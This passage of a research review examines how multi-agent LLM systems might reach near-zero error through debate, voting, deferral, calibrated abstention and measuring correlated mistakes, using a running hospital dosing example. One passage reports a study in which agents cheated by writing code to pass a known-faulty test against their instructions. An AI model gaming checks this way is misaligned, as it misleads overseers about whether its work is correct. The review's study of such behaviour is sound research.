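That is a large gain, but guessing at random would have been right 25% of the time, and a single agent that saw all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. The agents shared all of their private facts in only 6% of the puzzles. For this model, at least, putting all the evidence in one prompt worked much better than relying on agents to share it.

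### Cooperative debate

Instructions to cooperate seem to work better than instructions to compete. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven sets of text questions. The standard debate, in which agents look for the best answer together, beat a vote among five answers on four of the models, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. A version that forced one agent to oppose the other did worse than the vote on all five models, by 2.4 to 14.4 points. The cooperative debate produced one more answer than the vote and used longer prompts, so its small lead may come from extra computation.

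In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) used debate to find mistakes in another model's work. Two agents discuss whether a response contains an error, and a judge then decides. In the competitive version, the agents must defend opposite verdicts, so one of them always argues for the wrong verdict. Chen and colleagues saw agents in this version misstate the task, make overconfident claims and steer the discussion towards side issues.

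In the cooperative version, each agent adds what the other has missed. It must quote its evidence, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the source. It must also identify a possible flaw in its own argument and state how confident it is.

Chen and colleagues scored the systems with F2, which combines the share of errors a system catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and gives more weight to the first. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as debaters and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, cooperative debate scored 86.3%. The better of the two models scored 82.2% alone, and competitive debate scored 57.3%.

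Cooperative debate's advantage over competitive debate is convincing, but its advantage over a single model is less so, because F2 favours systems that flag many responses. If half the responses contained an error, a system that flagged every response would score 83% on F2. On F1, which weights precision and recall equally, cooperative debate improved on the single model by only 1.4 points.

### Training models for debate

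Developers usually train models to solve problems alone, so models may be bad at debate just because they haven't practised it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to judge between conflicting solutions. A model solves a mathematics problem several times, reads two of its own attempts, and writes a new answer. The training rewards the model when either the first attempts or the new answer is right.

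They also extend the urn model so that an agent adds some balls based on its own judgement of the arguments, as well as one ball for each answer it reads. In the dose example, suppose it adds five of these extra balls and, on average, four of them are for 200. The urn then holds 13 balls for 200 out of 20, and the expected belief rises from 60% to 65%. The martingale result no longer holds, because good arguments now count for more than bad ones. But each round adds the same number of balls to a fuller urn, so each round helps less than the one before.

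Whether debate helped five Qwen3-8B agents across four sets of mathematics problems depended on their training. One round of debate lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.6% after ordinary training, but raised it from 56.7% to 61.6% after training for debate.

But the debate used ten answers per problem, while the vote before it used five. Liu, Chen and colleagues also took a larger vote from the debate-trained model, with 32 answers per problem on three of the sets and four on the other, and it reached 65.0%. They didn't report a vote among ten answers, which would have been the fair comparison. Training can teach agents to use arguments, but it isn't yet clear that debating is a better use of computation than voting.

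### How discussion makes agents err together

Voting works best when agents make different mistakes, but discussion tends to make their answers more alike. On Bertalanič and Fortuna's academic questions, an average of 90% of Qwen agents agreed on an answer after debating, compared with 82% after revising their answers alone. Yet the debating teams were right less often, at 60.7% compared with 66.7%. Agents often switched to the previous round's most common answer. On the mathematics problems, reading just two other agents had almost as strong an effect as reading nine.

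The same thing happens when agents look for the cause of a failure. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) had agents review logs of their own team's work, including medical rehabilitation and financial trading, and vote on which part of the system had gone wrong. When the agents read one another's assessments before voting, they tended to blame the same part, and often the wrong one. Letting them question one another broke up the false agreement but didn't restore the lost accuracy. The method worked best when each agent wrote its own assessment and voted without seeing any others.

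Newer models may conform less. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees that included GPT-5.6 models debate 50 questions about political and social issues. In more than 90% of comparisons, an agent finished with the option it had started with. Agents reported strong agreement in at least 70% of replies when told to be friendly, but in less than 20% when told to be hostile. An agent that never changes its answer can't benefit from a debate, but these questions have no right answers, and agents might change their answers more readily on a dose calculation.

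Agents on a team can also go wrong together before reading one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code to pass the faulty test, so agents that did this were cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

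When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. Teammates couldn't have caused this increase. Vaid traced it to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated.

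By a rough calculation, if each agent in a panel of three cheats 7% of the time and none can see the others' work, all three would cheat in about 1 case in 2,900. With the extra sentence in every prompt, each would cheat about 44% of the time, and all three in about 1 case in 12.

Conformity also makes agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on academic questions, five agents unanimously gave a wrong answer on 2.4% of questions when they answered independently and on 16.4% after a debate. At those rates, a hospital that called the pharmacist only when its agents disagreed would miss about seven times as many wrong answers if the agents debated first.

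## The view that near-zero error requires declining some questions

Supporters of this view think every high-stakes system needs a way to defer, because no amount of voting, checking or discussion will make it right about everything. A hospital that calls the pharmacist when its AI agents disagree is already using deferral. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real-world questions are unanswerable, but that errors are still avoidable because a model can decline when it is uncertain. For example, if a child's chart doesn't give a weight, the model should ask for one.

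*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of declining some questions to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading errors against refusals. A modern system gives each answer a confidence score and returns the answer only if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions the system answers. If correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones, it also lowers the error rate on the answers that remain.

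### Errors on answered questions and errors overall

Let *c* be the coverage, *e* the error rate on the questions the system answers, and *h* the error rate of the person who handles the rest. The error rate of the whole arrangement is

$$c\,e + (1-c)\,h$$

Researchers usually report *e*, which means little without *c*, because a system that declines everything never makes a mistake. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that withholding answers at random reduces the number of errors without improving any decisions. If the hospital discarded half of its 300 doses at random, it would give about half as many wrong doses, but *e* would stay the same.

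Zellinger and Thomson used long reasoning as their signal for deferral, because models tend to reason for longer when they are unsure. They tested three models on 500 of the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Model | Error rate without deferral | Share deferred | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 2.8% | 7.5% | 1% or slightly less |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8% | 20% | about 3% |
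| OpenAI o3 | 3.8% | up to 20% | no improvement |

They suspect that the signal failed for o3 because of how OpenAI had optimised its reasoning. The Qwen3 result is also based on few mistakes. The model made 14 in total, and deferral moved nine or ten of them to the expert.

If the expert gets 5% of the deferred questions wrong, instead of none as Zellinger and Thomson assumed, the whole system's error rate is 0.925 × 1% + 0.075 × 5%, or 1.3%, which is still less than half of Qwen3's original error rate. But even if Qwen3 made no mistakes on the questions it kept, the expert's mistakes would leave an error rate of about 1 in 270. For the system to reach 1 in 10,000, the expert could then get at most 1 in 750 of the deferred questions wrong.

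That is demanding because the deferred questions are the hard ones. Qwen3 would have answered about a quarter of them incorrectly. Zellinger and Thomson warn that people may struggle with the same questions as the model, and recommend choosing experts by how well they do on hard problems. A pharmacist's average error rate is therefore too low a value for *h*.

### Which confidence signal to use

Suppose an agent is wrong on 1% of questions, and a hospital can defer at most 10% of all questions. To bring the error rate on the rest down to 1 in 10,000, the deferred questions have to include about 99% of the agent's mistakes. Few signals for choosing which questions to defer are close to accurate enough to do this.

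The simplest signal is stated confidence, which the model gives when asked how sure it is. Another is P(True), the probability the model assigns to the word "true" when asked whether its own answer is correct. A third is the size of the majority when a system samples many answers. Ding compared all three in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), using gpt-4.1-mini and 50 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA test. Majority size correlated most strongly with correctness, at 0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), though with so few questions the differences could be due to chance. None of the three was reliable enough to use alone.

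The best signal also varies from task to task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on school science questions. With its error rate held to 10%, the model could answer only 0.9% of questions when the signal was the average probability of the words in its answer, but 46.3% when it checked its own answers. On a test of common misconceptions, though, self-checking did worse than another signal calculated from word probabilities. A hospital would have to compare signals on its own cases.

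Ding's larger experiment shows that a large majority of a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. Fifty-three students on a graduate course asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models each question 50 times. In 77% of cases on GPQA, at least 80% of gpt-4.1's answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini did better when told to reason step by step, but its large majorities were still wrong 28% of the time.

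These figures may be too pessimistic. Ding notes that some answer keys look wrong, and in a follow-up on 48 of the questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58%, which is suspiciously low for such a strong model. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer stayed the same on only 35% of questions. Changing the order between samples would be an easy way to expose such misleading agreement.

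A second model can provide a more independent signal. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that a model's own probabilities show how confident it is but not whether that confidence is justified. In its method, a second model calculates how improbable the words of the answer are. An answer that is very improbable under the second model is probably wrong. The method needs no answer key, but it can't catch a mistake that both models would make.

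### Why a unanimous panel can be wrong

When agents choose between two answers independently, the odds that the majority is right are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵈ to 1, where *p* is each agent's accuracy and *d* is the majority's margin in votes. The same rule applies to MAKER's votes. Sasahara and colleagues give the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. An 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time. By the same formula, a unanimous panel would be wrong only about once in 142,000 cases.

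Shared mistakes make unanimity much weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose the hospital uses five agents, each right 95% of the time, and gives a dose only if all five agree. If their errors are independent, about 1 unanimous answer in 2.5 million would be wrong. But if 1 chart in 1,000 also has a misprint that leads every agent to the same wrong dose, about 1 unanimous answer in 770 would be wrong.

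A stricter rule makes this worse. If the hospital requires 20 agents to agree, coverage falls from 77% to 36%, and about 1 answer in 360 is wrong. Random slips now keep many panels from agreeing on the correct answer, while the misprinted charts still produce perfect agreement. Deferral catches only mistakes that come with some sign of doubt, so a system also needs checks that don't depend on the agents' confidence, such as comparing the chart with an earlier one.

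### Predicting failure and choosing a remedy

Before calling a person, a system could pass a doubtful question to a more expensive group of agents. Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a model can tell when this is worthwhile, in *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk, But Struggle to Predict Which Collaboration Protocol Pays Off* (2026). They ran gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems in four ways. These are the results on the 423 problems they set aside for testing:

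| Method | Problems solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One direct attempt | 56.3% | 18,200 |
| Repeated self-correction | 78.5% | 47,600 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 84.9% | 401,900 |
| Group deliberation | 88.9% | 622,100 |

After its direct attempt, the model estimated how likely its answer was to be right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one got the lower confidence 88% of the time. This is good but far from what near-zero error would require.

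Low confidence suggests that an answer is wrong, but the same score was much worse at showing which method to try next. Only 8.8% of problems were solved by the planner, executor and reviewer but not by the two methods that use less computation. When Yang, Jiang and colleagues used low confidence to pick out these problems, the average precision was 17%, so most of the picks were wrong. For the 4.2% of problems that only group deliberation solved, average precision was 10%.

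They also built a simple rule that kept the direct answer if the model's confidence beforehand was at least 70% and used self-correction otherwise. It solved 78.0% of the test problems using 45,000 tokens per problem. That beat a model told to choose among the methods, but self-correcting every answer would have solved 78.5% with only about 6% more tokens. Even a perfect choice among all four methods would have left 7.6% of problems unsolved, so the system would still have had to decline those.

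### What statistical guarantees cover

Answers given with 99% confidence aren't necessarily right 99% of the time. To set a confidence threshold with a known error rate, a system therefore needs a *calibration set*, a sample of earlier questions with known answers.

**Conformal risk control** is one way to use it. Suppose the hospital has 999 such questions and wants at most a 1% chance of giving out a wrong dose on the next one. For each threshold, it counts how many wrong doses the system would have given out. It then picks the loosest threshold for which

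$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given}+1}{999+1} \le 0.01$$

so at most nine wrong doses are allowed. The added 1 covers the worst case for the new question. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is no more likely than any of them to be one of the errors, and the 1% limit holds on average.

This limit counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the deferred ones. A system that answered only 5% of questions could meet it even if a fifth of its answers were wrong. The limit also holds only on average over the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too loose.

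Jung, Brahman and Choi offer a stronger guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* (2024). Their system predicts which of two texts people would prefer. It guarantees that its agreement with people will reach a chosen level, such as 90%, among the cases it judges. The guarantee allows for at most a small chance, say one in ten, that an unrepresentative calibration set will cause the system to miss that level. To choose a threshold, the system starts with the strictest one and calculates the highest disagreement rate that is plausible given the calibration results. It then loosens the threshold step by step and stops before this rate exceeds the limit on disagreement.

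To save money, the system also has a small model judge each case first, and a stronger model takes over only if the small one isn't confident enough. If the strongest model isn't confident enough either, the system declines to judge. To measure confidence, each model imitates several human judges with different tastes, and the system checks how much those imitated judges agree. This worked better than asking models to state their confidence, which even GPT-4 overstated.

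Jung and colleagues tested the guarantee on summaries, with 500 calibration cases and a target of 90% agreement. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data and judged 55.7% of cases. A simpler method used GPT-4 with the loosest threshold that had met the target on the calibration set. It judged slightly more cases but met the target only 47.5% of the time. Allowing for chance variation in the calibration set therefore made the result much more reliable while only slightly reducing the share of cases judged.

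*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses a similar upper limit for question answering, but near-zero targets need much more data. Even with 500 calibration answers, all correct, this kind of calculation can't support a limit below about 1 in 220 at 90% confidence.

Neither kind of guarantee applies to a particular patient. If 5% of the answers go to children, the system could get 20% of those wrong and all of the adults' answers right, and its overall error rate would still be 1%. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) aims to control the risk within each group instead, which requires enough calibration cases from every group.

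None of these guarantees hold when the new questions differ from the calibration set. A hospital that opened a children's ward, changed the layout of its charts or switched to a new model would have to calibrate again. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Moon calibrated small open models on one set of trivia questions and set the system to answer only when it was at least 75% likely to be right. On a second set, which included many obscure subjects, the system answered 29% of questions and scored worse than if it had answered none. When Moon calibrated on the second set and tested on the first, the system was too cautious.

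### How the cost of an error sets the threshold

If a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and declining earns nothing, a model that is right with probability *p* should answer when *p* − λ(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The confidence threshold for answering rather than declining is 50% if a mistake does as much harm as a right answer does good, 90% if it does nine times as much harm, and 99.99% if it does 9,999 times as much.

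In a hospital, declining also has a cost. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong dose, *a* the cost of calling the pharmacist, and *h* the pharmacist's error rate on the question. Answering is better when

$$p > 1 - h - \frac{a}{L}$$

If a call to a pharmacist costs $10 and a wrong dose costs $100,000, a model should defer to a perfect pharmacist whenever it is less than 99.99% likely to be right. If the pharmacist gets 1% of such questions wrong, that threshold falls to about 99%. Deferring a question that the model is 99.5% likely to get right would then add errors.

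### Whether models respond to stated penalties

The easiest way to apply such a threshold would be to put it in the prompt, but models have had little incentive to learn to follow one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. They propose tests that state the penalty for errors. According to Moon, the four leading models tested declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

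In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that models responded even less to penalties for wrong answers. They tested models released up to December 2025, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with penalties of up to 100 points. At 100 points, a model should answer only if it is 99% sure, but the models almost never declined, even on the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

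They then applied the threshold outside the model, using its stated confidence. This improved the average score of all ten models on that test under high penalties, but all ten still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. A correct threshold can't make up for inaccurate confidence estimates, and Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, for instance, differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

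Some models can work out whether to answer or decline, but often don't do so when answering a question. Wu, Tam and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025). When a wrong answer lost a point and a right one earned nothing, the models declined only 6–42% of science questions, although declining was always best. When they chose whether to open one of four boxes under the same rules, they declined 93–99% of the time. A later version of the paper reports that the models weighed the expected gain and loss in 95 of 100 sampled replies about boxes, but in 4 of 100 about science.

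Scores improved when the model used separate calls to answer the question, state its confidence, and decide whether to submit the answer. On medical licensing questions with a penalty of eight points, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.16 to 0.48 points per question. The average across six models rose from −0.57 to −0.16, which was still worse than declining every question.

A model that often declines isn't necessarily following the threshold it was given. Moon gave twelve versions of small open models a stated threshold of 75%, and they declined 20% of questions on average. Telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share they declined by 0.8 percentage points.

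Moon also applied the threshold outside the models, after calibrating P(True) on questions from the same test. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 90%, about one answer in nine was still wrong, so these small models declined almost every question without bringing their error rate near zero.

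## How often current models make the same mistakes

Every way of combining models works better when the models make mistakes on different questions. The models that are right can then outvote one that is wrong, a second model can catch the mistake, or the question can go to a person when the models disagree. Supporters and critics of voting both accept this, but they disagree about how often today's models fail on the same questions.

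Researchers count how often two models are wrong on the same question, and how often they then give the same wrong answer. The second number matters when models vote among many options, because wrong answers that differ from one another rarely win.

### Agreement on wrong answers

The broadest measurement comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, who compared more than 350 models. Most of the answers came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

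| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Almost every pair agreed more often than guessing would explain. Models from the same company agreed more, by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy made a bigger difference than coming from the same company. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models of average accuracy there share about 60% of their wrong answers, and two models each one standard deviation more accurate share about 74%.

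In one study, using one model's answers as the answer key for others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key contained some of the same wrong answers.

Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). According to Kim and colleagues, Goel's team found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves. The team's measure of similarity corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. If two models are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 82%, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway from 82% to perfect agreement and score 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

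Wrong answer keys could explain part of the link between models' accuracy and how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose a benchmark has 30 questions with wrong keys, and both models in a pair give the true answer to all of them. On other questions that both get wrong, they pick the same option a third of the time, as expected by chance. A weak pair marked wrong together on 300 questions, including those 30, then gives the same answer on 40% of them. A strong pair marked wrong together on 60 questions, including the same 30, gives the same answer on 67%. The strong pair looks more alike only because wrong keys account for a larger share of its apparent errors.

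### What nine models are worth

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

The nine models were each wrong on 28% to 36% of pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel had 2.18 effective votes, and five models already had an average of 1.96. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of pairs, practically the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

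All nine models agreed on 319 pairs, and 29 of those unanimous answers (9.1%) were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 1 unanimous answer in 5,000 would have been wrong.

Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task, about twice as many as the models. But the comparison favours people, because their answers also set the answer key. If most people misread a sentence, their reading counts as correct, and nine models that read it properly are all marked wrong. Kohli also simulated the human panels by drawing ten labels for each sentence pair from those the hundred people had given, instead of following ten people through the whole test.

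*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compares models with two human raters at diagnosing what kind of difficulty a student was having, using 100 items from school mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, three models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, while the two human raters agreed at about 0.59. The models matched the raters' final, agreed answers at only 0.52 to 0.60. Anyone judging the models' accuracy by their agreement with one another would have badly overestimated it.

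### Resampling one model and mixing several

Li and Hai asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items. The items were factual claims with evidence, worked solutions to school mathematics problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item four times, giving 174,384 votes.

Repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, so taking a majority of three made almost no difference. The correlation between these votes, measured by ρ, the weight of shared difficulty in the Gaussian model, had a median of 1.00. Between open models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6.

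This closely matches Kohli's result. The average correlation *r* between Kohli's judges was 0.39. At the judges' error rate of about one third, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.40. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

The near-copies may be partly due to the format, which made the models answer in one word without reasoning first. When Li and Hai let five models reason about the factual claims, the correlation among each model's own votes fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Reasoning also made different open models less alike on three of the four tasks. But it made no clear difference to eight models from leading developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their ρ fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on factual claims and from 0.78 to 0.76 on misconceptions, and both changes could be due to chance. In Kohli's study, step-by-step reasoning instead raised the average *r*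 from 0.39 to 0.46. So it isn't clear whether reasoning makes models' mistakes more or less alike.

### Setting the number of votes by the cost of an error

A panel doesn't have to use a simple majority. If approving a wrong dose does more harm than rejecting a right one, a hospital can require seven approvals out of nine. Li and Hai used half of their items to choose the best number of votes for each panel and the other half to test the choice. They measured loss as the share of good items rejected plus κ times the share of bad items approved. The weight κ, which they varied from ¼ to 4, reflects how common bad items are and how much harm a wrong approval does. Multiplied by 100, the average losses were:

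| How the panel decides | Loss |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Best threshold if errors were independent | 52.50 |
| Best threshold given the measured correlations | 50.77 |

About 82% of the improvement came from considering costs, which doesn't require measuring correlation. Modelling the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only another 3%. A better threshold is worth having, but it can't bring such a panel near zero error. With κ at 1, a loss of 50 could mean rejecting a quarter of the good items and approving a quarter of the bad ones.

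### How accuracy changes as agents are added

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, tested six small open models, collecting answers from up to 25 agents per problem for each model. Average accuracy across four sets of mathematics problems rose from 65.8% with one agent to 77.4% with 25. Most of the gain came from the first five agents, and adding more after ten helped little.

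Some of the test problems contained stray punctuation or misspellings. Adding agents raised accuracy on these too, but it didn't close the gap with clean problems. Real misspellings from Wikipedia lowered accuracy by about 8% no matter how many agents voted. A misspelling appears in every agent's prompt, so it can mislead them all.

Larger panels of different models don't always do better either. When Li and Hai enlarged their panels from 3 models to 25, the loss fell from 0.245 to 0.194 on factual claims but rose from 0.895 to 0.921 on worked mathematics solutions, where many of the smaller models were only about as accurate as guessing.

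The gain was smallest in a test of rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions from 15 open models and averaged them on a logarithmic scale, in teams of up to 30 agents from the same model. Averaging should suit these questions, because on that scale an estimate ten times too high can cancel one ten times too low.

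A team of 30 typically had an error only 1.7% smaller than a single agent's. If each agent had been as likely to guess too high as too low on every question, the error would have shrunk by 74–79%. Instead, a model's answers to a question tended to miss in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič split the variance of the errors into *A*, which comes from the model's average error on each question, and *B*, the scatter of its answers around that average. A team of *N* agents has a variance of

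$$A + \frac{B}{N}$$

In the typical model, *A* made up 90.6% of the total, so thirty agents reduce a variance of 1 only to 0.906 + 0.094/30, or about 0.91.

Different models also made similar errors. All of them tended to overestimate quantities below about two million and underestimate larger ones. But this tendency explained only about 17% of *A*, and the models' errors remained strongly correlated after Fortuna and Bertalanič accounted for it.

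### Hard questions, ambiguous labels and wrong keys

Voting among models works less well when they make the same errors on hard questions. But ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can make the models look more alike than they are.

Kohli tried to account for difficulty by sorting the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. If the models had erred independently within each group, the panel would have scored about 94% instead of 72%. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with ten groups. But these groups measure difficulty for people, and a pair that people find easy can still mislead most models. Such differences between questions are enough to make models fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee's argument shows.

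Ambiguity doesn't explain much of the correlation either. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Differences in definition may matter more. On the pairs that all nine models got wrong, about half of the errors came from answering "contradiction" too readily, perhaps because the models used the word more loosely than the people did.

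Tasks with reliable answer keys give clearer evidence of real shared mistakes. Li and Hai themselves planted the errors in the mathematics solutions and programs, and confirmed that each altered program failed a test. The correlations between models still averaged at least 0.4 in absolute value on every task. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' test with random strings also suggests shared habits, since those questions had no right answers.

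Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the answer key for the Fermi questions and flagged 5.5% of its answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the average error that models shared on a question by only 5.3%, so wrong answers in the key were not the main cause of the shared error. But these models made many real mistakes, with answers off by a factor of more than 100 on 30–63% of questions.

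A few errors in the answer key distort the measured correlation much more when models are accurate. Suppose the key is wrong on 1 question in 200, and two models independently make mistakes on 1 in 200 of the remaining questions. Each model is marked wrong about 1% of the time, and the correlation *r* between their measured errors is about 0.5, even though their real mistakes are independent.

This makes a result from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) hard to interpret. The paper tested 67 models from 21 developers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Any system that picks one of their answers, whether by voting or by choosing the best model for each question, would fail those problems too. The Gaussian model, fitted to pairs of language models, predicted that all 67 would fail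 on only about 2%. Turkmen and colleagues found that it fitted twelve models well, but it may underestimate how often a much larger panel fails together.

But 5.2% is suspiciously high. In Zellinger and Thomson's test, Qwen3 alone got only 2.8% wrong on 500 of the hardest problems from the same collection. It would be strange for 67 models, some of them newer and stronger, to all fail on almost twice that share. Wrong answer keys would produce this pattern, as would a grading program that rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. Chen had already replaced one grading program that misjudged a model's accuracy by 26 percentage points. Someone would have to read the 17 problems to know how many of these failures are real.

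Researchers can find some shared mistakes without an answer key. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Two models that each accept both claims must share a mistake. They estimated that up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone could prove that at least 11% were. A hospital could apply the test by asking models separately whether a dose is above the maximum and whether it is within it. But the test can't detect the more dangerous mistakes, in which models consistently choose the wrong claim.

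### What is known about the strongest models

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026. The tests by Chen and by Li and Hai include some leading models from mid-2026, but Li and Hai ran their main test with reasoning turned off.

Accurate models are also harder to study because they make few mistakes. To get stable estimates, Li and Hai left out models that approved fewer than 5% or more than 95% of the good or bad items in a task. When they turned reasoning on, they couldn't estimate the correlation on programs for any pair of the eight leading models. Their figure of 0.6 therefore describes models that were wrong fairly often. We can infer little from it about which questions a model that fails once in 10,000 would get wrong.

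The available evidence suggests that correlation rises with accuracy. On film reviews, where models correctly judged whether the writer liked the film 91–96% of the time, Turkmen and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.90, although disputed labels may have contributed. More accurate models can still make fewer mistakes together. By Eckhardt and Lee's formula, two models that each have an error rate *q*, and whose errors have correlation *r*, are both wrong with probability *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*). If each is wrong 10% of the time and *r* is 0.4, both are wrong on 4.6% of questions. If each is wrong 1% of the time and *r* is 0.8, both are wrong on only 0.8%, although combining them removes a smaller share of their errors.

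### Using models from different developers

Using models from different developers has done little to reduce the measured rate of shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues paired 15 open models and counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families lowered *r* from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

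Eckhardt and Lee's formula helps explain why. If two models each accept 10% of false claims, lowering *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping *r* at 0.36 but using models that each accept only 7% reduces it to 2.8%. The benefit of a less similar partner can therefore be lost if that partner is also less accurate.

Whether two models share a developer doesn't reliably predict how similar their mistakes are, either. On medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found a ρ of 0.7–0.8 between models from the same family and 0.4–0.5 between models from different families. Li and Hai, however, found no clear difference after allowing for capability. In Kohli's test, the three most similar pairs all came from different developers, and Claude and Gemini were the most alike. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the panel's worth from 2.18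 votes to 1.93.

Mixing models did help on the Fermi questions. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% smaller than the average for teams made from just one of the five. But the mixture wasn't clearly better than a team of only its best member. They tried 4,928 mixtures of their 15 models, and none significantly beat a team of the most accurate one.

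### Choosing models that complement one another

A designer can instead measure which models fail together and choose a panel accordingly. On a general-knowledge test, Turkmen and colleagues found that a panel of the six most accurate models had an error rate of 14.9%, compared with 14.1% for six models chosen by how much information each added. The gain on medical questions was about the same. Just avoiding models that gave similar answers worked less well on the medical questions, because it brought weak models into the panel.

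*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares 200 panels chosen for diversity with equally capable panels on ten benchmarks. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten. On WorldSense, a reasoning test, they gave 3.2 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 4.6 for the other panels. On school mathematics, the figures were 2.2 and 2.4.

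The largest reduction, 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The diverse panels also gave 1.2 fewer right answers per 100, because they left 5.5 more questions without a majority answer. That could be worthwhile in a hospital, where questions without a majority answer can go to the pharmacist.

### Changing the prompt or the evidence

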